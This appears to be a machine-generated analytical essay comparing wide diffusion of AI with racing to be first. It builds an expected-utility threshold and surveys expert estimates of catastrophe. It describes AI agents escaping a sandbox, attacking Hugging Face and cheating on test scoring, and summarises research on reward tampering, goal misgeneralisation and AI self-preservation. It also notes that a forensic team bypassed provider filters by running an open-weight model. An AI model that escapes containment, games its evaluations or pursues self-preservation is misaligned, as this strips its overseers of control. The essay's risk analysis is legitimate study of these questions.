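# Spreading AI Widely or Racing to Be First: How the Choice Depends on the Chance That the First Advanced AI Is Catastrophic

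## The two strategies and the claim that links them

People who expect artificial intelligence to overtake human ability disagree about who should hold it. Some favour diffusion (also called proliferation), which means deliberately spreading AI capability among many holders. Others favour racing, which means trying to get one chosen project, usually the one they think most careful or trustworthy, to advanced AI first. A common argument says the choice depends only on how likely the first advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. On this view, diffusion makes sense only if a catastrophe is almost certain, and racing is better if the first system is likely to be friendly.

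The argument is appealing if the first advanced AI will dominate every later one. A friendly first system would then protect everybody, and giving the same capability to hundreds of other groups would only create more chances for somebody to build a bad one. If the first system is nearly certain to be disastrous, spreading the capability adds little risk, and many AIs holding one another in check may be the best remaining chance. This reasoning depends on the assumptions that being first determines the outcome and that having many AIs is worthwhile only in desperate cases. It also uses terms, especially "friendly", that different writers define differently.

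### Terms

Advanced AI here means a system that can outperform people at nearly all the tasks that confer power, including AI research. Much of the literature instead uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a machine with something like human breadth of ability, or superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. AI research is part of the definition of advanced AI because a system that is good at it can help build its own successor. I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then leave human intelligence far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from this idea.

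A friendly AI acts for the good of people in general. This usage goes back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where "Friendly" means benevolent. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe such systems as acting with human benefit in mind, and concede that nobody has specified exactly what this involves. An obedient AI does whatever its holder wants. It would help a tyrant build a tyranny, while a friendly AI would not, a difference that is easy to overlook if one imagines a decent holder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists takeover by misaligned AI and takeover by whichever people control superintelligence as separate dangers. Making AI perfectly obedient would deal with the first danger but do nothing about the second.

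Catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and p is the probability that the first advanced AI is catastrophic. This definition deliberately excludes some terrible outcomes. If a dictator used an obedient AI to rule forever, for example, that would not count towards p, because a human would still control the future.

The remaining terms describe how power is divided among the competitors. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to stop every rival for good. A project or AI that has such a lead and uses it is a single winner. Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader and covers any world with one top-level decision-maker, such as a world government that nobody raced to create. In a many-AI world, several advanced AIs coexist and none can dominate the rest. A hard takeoff is a jump from modest to far superhuman ability that happens too fast for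 others to react. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) describes one in which an AI is as clever as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. A hard takeoff is the most direct route to a single winner, but either can happen without the other. A project might pull ahead over years until nobody could catch it, or several projects might go through the same fast jump within days of one another.

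### What a holder receives

"Spreading AI" can mean publishing a paper or giving away a finished system, and these affect recipients very differently. For the choice between diffusion and racing, the most important question about any transfer is whether the recipient becomes a rival developer, able to build and improve systems independently, or remains a user of someone else's.

Publishing ideas alone does the least to spread AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, judged papers and data more essential to research than code and less dangerous to share, since it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. Researchers can struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from a paper because those results depend so much on fine adjustments and on the hardware. Published ideas therefore mainly help those who already have skilled staff and hardware, who are already the closest to being rivals.

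Code gives the recipient more to work with. Krakovna warned that if somebody released all the code needed to run an AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it would be difficult to shut the program down or keep it from copying itself across the internet. In today's systems, most of the ability is in the weights, the numbers that training produces. When a developer releases the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model without paying to train it, and the developer can no longer block particular uses. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, quotes an account of a forensic analysis that involved submitting real attack commands to AI models. The commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The analysts then completed the work by running an open-weight model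 on their own machines, which an attacker could also have done.

With paid access, by contrast, the customer is only a user, however capable the model is. The customer sends requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor or refuse those requests or cut off the service.

Computing power also matters, though early discussions of openness tended to treat it as secondary. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, research director of the newly founded laboratory OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that powerful ideas were scarce and that massive clusters of machines mattered less. According to OpenAI (2024), the laboratory's leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and that they would need billions of dollars a year. A group with open weights and a single server has an AI that no company can switch off, but it cannot keep up with a developer that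 trains new models on a hundred thousand chips. With large-scale computing power, the same group becomes a rival with a head start. If the weights are those of an advanced AI, each copy is by definition a first-rate AI researcher, and the group can have as many as its machines can run.

A billion people could use AI every day without living in a many-AI world, if they were all customers of one developer. Transfers bring such a world closer only if they create independent holders, and even then may not help much if those holders cannot keep pace with the leader.

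### From open-source AI to OpenAI

This dispute began before any AI system was capable enough to make it urgent. Hibbard (2008), in *Open Source AI*, wanted the design of AI to be public, mainly because he feared that AI would let a small group take dictatorial control over everyone else. He argued that openness would discourage corruption among the designers and let many people search the design for errors. He answered the objection that malicious or incompetent people could also use the design by saying that competent and benign developers must outcompete them and that "good guy" AIs must restrain "bad guy" AIs. He expected progress to be gradual enough for politics to catch up, with perhaps years or decades between human-level AI and any explosive growth in intelligence. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an open-source system, were more tentative. They distrusted self-appointed elites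 and argued that secrecy offers poor protection when leaders can be subverted, outsiders can use force and insiders can defect. But they also granted that terrorists might adapt an open project, and said that neither approach was a panacea.

Hibbard had asked whether the Singularity Institute, the organisation around Eliezer Yudkowsky, meant to create a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. This is the purest form of racing, in which a small, careful team gets the first system right and relies on it to handle everything that follows. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) attributes such a plan to the institute as of about 2013, when it was called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dai thinks the plan was bad even given what people knew then, partly because success would have put world-altering power in the hands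 of a small group. In the comments on the essay, one participant with long experience of the institute's researchers doubts that this was ever their main strategy. Another makes a point that applies to the whole subject. The case for the plan was always that it was very bad but every alternative was worse, so refuting it requires comparing it with the alternatives as well as listing its faults.

OpenAI's original plan combined the two strategies: it would race to build general AI before Google, then spread what it had built. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a mission to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", the distributed future that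 seemed safest to him. Until the technology was spread, a few people would be in charge of it, since Altman suggested that a board of five should decide how to use it when it was not obvious what would serve "the good of the world". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own releases.

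OpenAI's public announcement emphasized spreading AI widely. On 11 December, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. It said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The quoted wording comes from the version of the press release that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* and that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the next day. The announcement now on OpenAI's website omits "safely", the word that made the promise of wide distribution conditional.

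Alexander quotes at length from an interview that Musk and Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk described two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and the other a small number, and said that many was probably better. Altman wanted AI to be free for anybody to use, and did not want one entity to be "a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether giving everyone AI would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if Dr. Evil got hold of a single supreme AI, nothing could counteract it.

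The founders' private correspondence has the same emphasis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, a laboratory Google had bought, was causing him extreme mental stress because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a later email, which Tech Emails lists among the lawsuit documents, Sutskever told Musk that he shared the concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk later told an interviewer that he had envisioned OpenAI as an open-source counterweight to Google's power in AI (Fortune, 2023).

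The founders soon narrowed what they meant to spread. Alexander had responded to the announcement by arguing that openness would help the careless. When a correspondent raised this objection with Musk in January 2016, Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should enjoy the fruits of AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. By June, OpenAI (2016) described its mission as distributing AI's benefits widely and evenly. This differs from spreading AI itself, because people who receive only benefits or access to a finished product depend on whoever runs the system. If that operator turns bad, they have no AI of their own to oppose it.

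### Fear of the holder and fear of the machine

Musk and Altman argued mostly about power. They worried about who would hold the strongest AI, a concern that makes sense only if the AI does what its holder wants. An "extension of individual human wills" is a fair description of such an obedient AI. Alexander objected that asking who will use a superintelligence assumes that somebody can.

Another argument for diffusion concerns loss of control, the danger that the first advanced AI escapes everyone's control, including its makers'. Spreading the capability might then help because the runaway system would face other AIs strong enough to restrain it. The claim that diffusion makes sense only when catastrophe is almost certain belongs to this argument, since p is the probability of such an escape. In his answer about Dr. Evil, Altman also mentioned the possibility that a single AI "goes off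 the rails" by itself. He put misuse and loss of control in one sentence, and many later discussions have not separated them, although Goertzel and Pitt had already noted in 2012 that some people thought an AGI going wrong on its own was less of a risk than a less advanced one in immoral hands.

The arguments from loss of control and from power should be kept separate because the same news can weaken one and strengthen the other. If researchers found a reliable way to make AI obey, the argument from loss of control would become much weaker, but the argument from power would become stronger, because a perfectly obedient AI is more useful to a would-be dictator than an erratic one. Strict public oversight of the leading project would ease fears about its owners but do much less about a system that they cannot control.

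The argument from power is also hard to reconcile with the word "only" in the claim. Suppose someone puts p at 1 per cent but sees a 40 per cent chance that the owners of a winning, obedient AI would use it to rule everyone else. The claim implies that she should race, because catastrophe is very unlikely. Yet she would have a serious reason to prefer diffusion even if p were zero. She could reply that a first AI can be non-catastrophic without being friendly, since one that merely obeys leaves her at the mercy of whoever gives the orders.

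## The probability at which the better choice changes

The danger that an owner will use an obedient AI to rule everyone else is separate from p, and the claim is easiest to examine without it. Suppose, then, that the first advanced AI will be either friendly or catastrophic. The argument for racing now has four premises:

1. If people race, the chosen project reaches advanced AI first.
2. The first advanced AI gains a decisive advantage, so its behaviour settles the future for everybody.
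3. It is catastrophic with probability p, and otherwise friendly.
4. Diffusion will probably end badly, because one dangerous AI among hundreds could be enough to ruin things for everyone.

The conclusion is that people should race unless p is close to 1. The first three premises determine the value of racing for a given p, but the fourth is much vaguer. Someone who gives diffusion a 45 per cent chance of ending well and someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance can both say that it will probably end badly, but they should switch strategies at very different values of p.

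### Deriving the rule

The standard way to compare two gambles is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the gamble with the higher total. This is expected-utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends. Using the theory requires a number for how good each outcome is, but the scale has no natural zero or unit. The entry compares it to temperature, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

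One can therefore choose two of the values freely. Let a friendly single winner be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Racing then has an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

Diffusion has an expected value of D, so it is the better choice when D is greater than 1 − p. Rearranged, the condition is

p > 1 − D.

The threshold is therefore 1 − D. If D is 0.3, for example, the person regards diffusion as being as good as a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of a friendly single winner and a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. She might be certain that diffusion would lead to a mediocre world, rather than to either of those outcomes, and value that world at 0.3. Someone who preferred a many-AI world even to a friendly single winner could put D above 1, and would then favour diffusion whatever the value of p.

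Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews a rule that Pauker and Kassirer proposed almost fifty years earlier. Let r be the extra harm from failing to treat a sick patient, divided by the extra harm from treating a healthy one. A doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + r). In the AI case, diffusion corresponds to treatment, and a first AI that would be catastrophic corresponds to illness. Choosing diffusion over racing gains D if the first AI would be catastrophic and loses 1 − D if it would be friendly, so r is D/(1 − D) and the threshold is again 1 − D.

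### What "almost certain" requires

The table applies the rule to four illustrative values of D and shows which strategy is better at three values of p.

| Value of diffusion (D) | Threshold | Better if p is 20% | Better if p is 50% | Better if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | Racing | Racing | Racing |
| 0.3 | 70% | Racing | Racing | Diffusion |
| 0.6 | 40% | Racing | Diffusion | Diffusion |
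| 0.9 | 10% | Diffusion | Diffusion | Diffusion |

The common claim is right for the person in the first row, who should race unless the first AI is "almost certain" (more than 95 per cent likely) to be catastrophic. But she rates diffusion as barely better than catastrophe. Someone with a D of 0.3, which is still a bleak view, should switch to diffusion at 70 per cent. Someone with a D of 0.6 should switch at 40 per cent, when the first AI is still more likely to be friendly than not. The claim therefore holds only for someone who already thinks diffusion is nearly hopeless, and she needs to give reasons for that opinion as well as for her estimate of p.

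People who have thought about D disagree widely about it. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander granted that if AI rose slowly from below human ability to above it, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, and people could adjust them until the AIs cooperated well. He thought OpenAI's plan to spread AI made most sense in that case. He thought making sure everyone had an AI would be useless in a hard takeoff, because so little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point where nobody "has" the AIs.

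The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, are more hopeful about a world with many AIs. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI wins, people have roughly a 10 per cent chance of safety. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Under the rule, p is 90 per cent, so diffusion has to be worth only a little more than 0.1 to be the better choice. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge many AIs to be safer, but they concede that the ranking could reverse if the AIs fought long wars with humans as the civilian casualties.

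Their comparison is between a world with one dominant AI and a world with several, so it bears more directly on M, the value of a many-AI world, than on D, the value of spreading AI. Spreading AI could still end with one AI dominant. Suppose, for illustration, that M is 0.6 but diffusion has only an even chance of producing a many-AI world. If it doesn't, the quickest recipient builds a single dominant AI, and that outcome is worth 0.1 on average because quick builders tend to be careless. D is then 0.35, and the threshold is 65 per cent instead of 40. Someone can therefore favour a many-AI world and still have good reason to doubt that giving AI away is the way to get one.

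### When the first AI is probably friendly

The other half of the common claim, that racing is better if the first system is likely to be friendly, also depends on D. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both figures. The estimates are for AI in general rather than the first advanced system, but they make 20 per cent a reasonable value to try.

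If p is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.8, so a person with a D of 0.6 should race but a person with a D of 0.9 should choose diffusion. If the second person raced, she would have an 80 per cent chance of a friendly AI, which would improve on diffusion by only 0.1, and a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe, in which she would lose the whole 0.9.

It may be easier to start from p and ask how good diffusion would have to be. Nixon and colleagues recommend that doctors reason this way, because they often have an estimate of how likely a patient is to be ill but no agreed way to add up medical, financial and other harms. In one example, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection, and about a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worth giving only if failing to treat a patient who needs them is at least about 16 times as bad as treating one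 who does not. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and advise waiting.

If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the ratio is four. Diffusion must therefore save at least four times as much in the catastrophic case as it gives up in the friendly case, which requires a D of at least 0.8. Someone who cannot put a number on diffusion may still be able to say whether it is better or worse than an 80 per cent chance of a friendly single winner and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

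### When failure is worse than extinction

Catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control, and some ways of losing control could be worse than extinction. An AI might keep people alive in conditions so bad that they would rather not exist. To allow for this, let extinction stay at 0 and let a failed single winner be worth −c. Racing then has an expected value of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−c) = 1 − p(1 + c),

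and diffusion is better when

p > (1 − D)/(1 + c).

If the person who values diffusion at only 0.05 thinks a failed single winner would be as much worse than extinction as a friendly one would be better, then c is 1 and her threshold falls from 95 per cent to 47.5 per cent. She still thinks diffusion is nearly hopeless, but she should now choose it even at a 48 per cent chance of catastrophe, when the first AI is slightly more likely to be friendly.

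Medical thresholds are also sensitive to how people weigh harms against benefits. In *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, the prevalence needed to justify deploying a tool universally is 80 per cent if a benefit counts for a quarter as much as a harm, and 20 per cent if it counts for four times as much.

The fall to 47.5 per cent assumes that D stays at 0.05, but a many-AI world could also turn out worse than extinction. Suppose diffusion has a probability g of turning out as good as a friendly single winner, and otherwise turns out as bad as a failed one. The threshold is then 1 − g, whatever the size of c, because the extra harm counts equally against both strategies. Outcomes worse than extinction lower the threshold only if a single winner can fail in worse ways than a many-AI world can, or is more likely to fail in those ways.

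### Uncertainty about p

Estimates of p are shaky, but under expected-utility theory this uncertainty does not itself favour either strategy, provided that D is fixed and people must choose without learning more. Suppose one person is confident that p is 50 per cent, while another thinks 10 per cent and 90 per cent equally likely. Racing is worth 0.5 to the first person. To the second, it is worth 0.9 if p is 10 per cent and 0.1 if p is 90 per cent, which also averages to 0.5. The two values match because each extra percentage point of p lowers the value of racing by the same amount. If D is 0.4, both people should race.

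The average that matters is the arithmetic mean, which can be far from the value a person thinks most likely. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to emphasise that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. This helps people picture the world they probably live in, but it can mislead them about which strategy to choose. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that p is 1 per cent but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 81 per cent. Her average is then 9 per cent. If she values diffusion at 0.95, her threshold is 5 per cent and she should choose diffusion, even though p is probably well below the threshold.

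Some people doubt that a guess about AI should carry the same weight as the known odds of a roulette wheel. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, defends the standard view, arguing that the distinction between known risks and "ambiguous" ones is a matter of perception and unnecessary to the theory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that ignorance is the main source of uncertainty about AI risk and recommends measures that show how much is unknown. Its example is a six-sided die with only three sides revealed, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and as many as four could, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6 and its "Plausibility" is 4/6.

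If the evidence about AI showed only that p was between 10 and 90 per cent, the threshold rule would not settle the choice for any D between 0.1 and 0.9. People would need another rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several. A particularly cautious one ranks each option by the lowest expected value consistent with the evidence. Racing would then score 0.1 and lose to diffusion with D fixed at 0.4, whereas averaging would favour racing. But D is at least as hard to estimate as p. If D could be anything from 0.05 to 0.75, diffusion would score only 0.05, and the cautious rule would also favour racing.

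A dislike of gambling raises a similar difficulty. Some philosophers think it is rational to prefer a guaranteed cup of coffee to a coin toss for two cups or none, even for someone who would enjoy the second cup as much as the first. A person with this attitude might choose diffusion at a p somewhat below the threshold if she expected it to lead reliably to a tolerable world. But if she thought diffusion would end in either great success or disaster, neither option would be safe.

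The spread of estimates also matters under the standard theory if people can learn more before they commit. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of information as the expected gain from deciding with it instead of without it. With a D of 0.4, the person who thinks 10 and 90 per cent are equally likely expects 0.5 from racing at once. If she could first find out which figure was right, she would race at 10 per cent, for 0.9, and choose diffusion at 90 per cent, for 0.4. Her average would rise to 0.65. The person who was certain of 50 per cent would gain nothing by waiting.

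### What the rule takes for granted

Anyone who uses the threshold treats p and D as separate numbers that can be specified before choosing, and also relies on four premises that are easy to miss.

She first assumes that p is the same under both strategies, but expected-utility theory does not require this. In the expected-utility entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, each outcome has a probability conditional on the act chosen. The p in the value of racing should therefore be the probability of catastrophe if people race, which may be quite different from a general forecast.

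*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories whose race has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 5.8 per cent under a common rule. The 75 per cent is a starting assumption, but the gap is still 21 percentage points when the model starts from 25 per cent. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise argue that an international race would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Diffusion could also increase the danger. The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a close competitor, and that sharing its results would help create more competitors. If the strategies carry different dangers, only the p for racing should be compared with the threshold, and the dangers of diffusion should be counted by lowering D.

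A second assumption is that D does not depend on p. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes how a similar assumption can fail in medicine. The classic treatment threshold works only if the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. For a patient at risk of a second blood clot, the clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, so the ordinary formula counts it twice.

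Whatever makes the first advanced AI hard to build safely probably makes later ones hard to build safely too. A high p would then go with a low M, and so with a low D. Because D would change with p, finding the threshold would require comparing the strategies at each value of p. Diffusion might lose its advantage when p is high, which is when people recommend it as a last resort. The spread of estimates could also matter, since AIs built by similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

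The third assumption is that racing ensures that the chosen project wins. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair contest because he skips the testing. A supporter who puts Dr. Good's p into the rule is therefore evaluating an AI that will probably never be the first. If the chosen project might lose, the value of racing becomes an average over all the possible winners, whose risks may differ greatly. More dangerous rivals would lower that average, so diffusion would become the better choice at a lower p for the chosen project.

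Finally, the rule compares only two options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the risk at 15 per cent and models a leading and a lagging state that can each race or pause. Each state has its own threshold for how bad a loss of control must be before it prefers to pause, provided that the other pauses too. One state may therefore be willing to pause while the other still expects to gain by racing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also mention that people could resolve never to build general AIs that seek power, or could find ways to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If one of these alternatives were feasible and better than both racing and diffusion, the probability threshold would determine only which of those two was second best.

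## How likely the first AI is to be catastrophic

The threshold rule requires a value for p, and published estimates cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. They range from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that spread is disagreement. The rest arises because people are answering different questions, since p combines several uncertainties and depends on which project finishes first.

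### What has to go wrong

A catastrophe requires three things. The first advanced AI must have aims that would kill people or take away their control of the future if it pursued them. It must be able to act on those aims despite its makers' attempts to contain it. And people must be unable to stop it later or to recover from what it has done.

To find p, one multiplies the probability of bad aims by the probability that a system with bad aims could act on them, and then by the probability that its actions would do permanent damage. With invented figures of 60, 50 and 50 per cent, the result is

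0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Someone else could reach the same 15 per cent by thinking that bad aims are unlikely but would certainly be fatal. The two agree on p but should react very differently to the same evidence. If researchers proved that the first AI would have bad aims, the first person's p would rise to 25 per cent and the second's to 100.

Splitting p up also shows a weakness in the rule, which treats every AI that isn't catastrophic as friendly. The first person sees a 60 per cent chance of bad aims but only a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. In the remaining 45 per cent, people contain or shut down the badly aimed AI in time, and some other project may then try. If she values that outcome at 0.5, racing is worth 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.63, rather than the 0.85 she would get from the rule.

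Supporters of racing who rely on containment to keep p low face a further difficulty, because they also assume that the first AI gains a decisive advantage. An AI strong enough to stop every rival project for good would probably also be too strong for its makers to stop, unless they had some control that outsiders lacked, such as over the power supply to its machines. If it were too strong for them, the second and third probabilities would be close to 1, and p would be close to the chance of bad aims, which is 60 per cent in the example.

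### When somebody else wins

Even a sound estimate for one project gives the wrong p if another project gets there first. Suppose the chosen project's AI would have a 30 per cent risk of being catastrophic, while the AI of its less careful rival would have an 80 per cent risk. A supporter who looks only at the chosen project will say that racing is worth 0.7. If the two are equally likely to win, it is worth

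0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The rule should therefore use a p of 55 per cent. Someone who values diffusion at 0.6 would race using the first figure but choose diffusion with the second.

The threshold for this overall p is still 1 − D, but the chosen project must be much safer to stay below it. Let s be the chosen project's own risk. With even odds and a rival at 80 per cent, racing is worth 0.5(1 − s) + 0.1, so diffusion is better when

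s > 1.2 − 2D.

For someone with a D of 0.4, the threshold for the chosen project falls from 60 per cent to 40. With a D of 0.5, it falls from 50 to 20. With a D of 0.6, it falls to zero, because even a perfectly safe project that wins half the time offers no more than 0.6.

The supporter can reply that if her project dropped out, the rival would certainly win, leaving everyone with a value of 0.2. This is a good argument against standing aside, but it does not make racing better than diffusion, valued at D = 0.6, unless her project has more than an 80 per cent chance of winning. She may be able to argue that this value of D is too high, since the careless rival would still exist under diffusion and might even benefit from what others gave away.

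### The case for near-certainty

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarises their position. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives three of their reasons. First, the goals that developers specify in training will not remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, which makes bad aims likely. Second, AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, so the system will probably be able to act on those aims. Third, developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so engineers cannot inspect what a network is planning, and anybody is unlikely to notice in time.

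The best reply is that not knowing a system's goals justifies doubt, which is far weaker than 95 per cent confidence that the goals are bad. Training shapes behaviour, and developers who cannot read a network can still observe what it does. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a very capable system could do enormous harm with only slightly wrong goals, so developers must get the goals almost exactly right without being able to see them. The central disagreement is over how much error is tolerable, which no one has measured.

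Their conclusion is also conditional. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". His claim therefore concerns an AI built soon, and allows for a much lower p if methods and understanding improve before anyone builds one.

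### The case for a serious but unknown risk

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how ordinary training could produce bad aims. If developers state a goal loosely, the AI may satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, as people do when they exploit loopholes in the law. Even if the stated goal is perfect, the AI may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour throughout training and diverges only when the system is in use. An AI might also seize control of the mechanism that rewards it, and it would then have reason to protect itself and gather resources to keep the rewards coming. Self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them even when its instructions look harmless.

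Bengio and his co-authors describe the danger as one of "extreme severity and unknown likelihood" and invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for evaluating such risks carefully before taking them. A critic can object that listing ways to lose control shows only that it could happen. Bengio and his co-authors themselves say that nobody has proved these scenarios impossible, which is a weak claim. The precautionary principle also does little to help choose between racing and diffusion, since both involve building the dangerous AI.

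Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. People could also use it to check the actions of riskier systems. If the first advanced AI were a Scientist AI, it might be far less likely to have bad aims. But developers want agents that can carry out long tasks, and Bengio and colleagues expect that some operators would knowingly deploy a self-preserving AI for profit or out of malice. Whether the design lowers p depends on whether the developers who adopt it finish first.

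### The case for a low risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. In their view, an intelligent system becomes powerful only if people give it important work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to happen only after it has proved reliable in less important work. People would then discover most failures early enough to correct them. On this account, the second and third probabilities are low regardless of the first.

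However, people may hand over power faster than this. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that companies began in 2026 to use AI agents that contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. A system may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to discover how the test was scored and cheat on it.

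Both sides can cite this episode. The agents acted on an aim their developer did not intend and got past the barriers around them, so the second probability is clearly above zero even for systems well short of advanced AI. But investigators could reconstruct what had happened, so this was the sort of early, correctable failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The episode counts more against their position if later systems learn to behave well during early, low-stakes work and badly once the stakes are high.

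### What experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and it published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

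*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous survey, which reached 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median answer to the same question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By the next survey, about a year later, the median had doubled but the mean had risen by only two points. Someone who wants to give every respondent equal weight in the threshold rule should use the mean.

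Critics have objected to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who fear an AI apocalypse. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent, so the exact wording made little difference. But all four questions concerned outcomes like extinction, and researchers who disliked the subject could still have stayed away.

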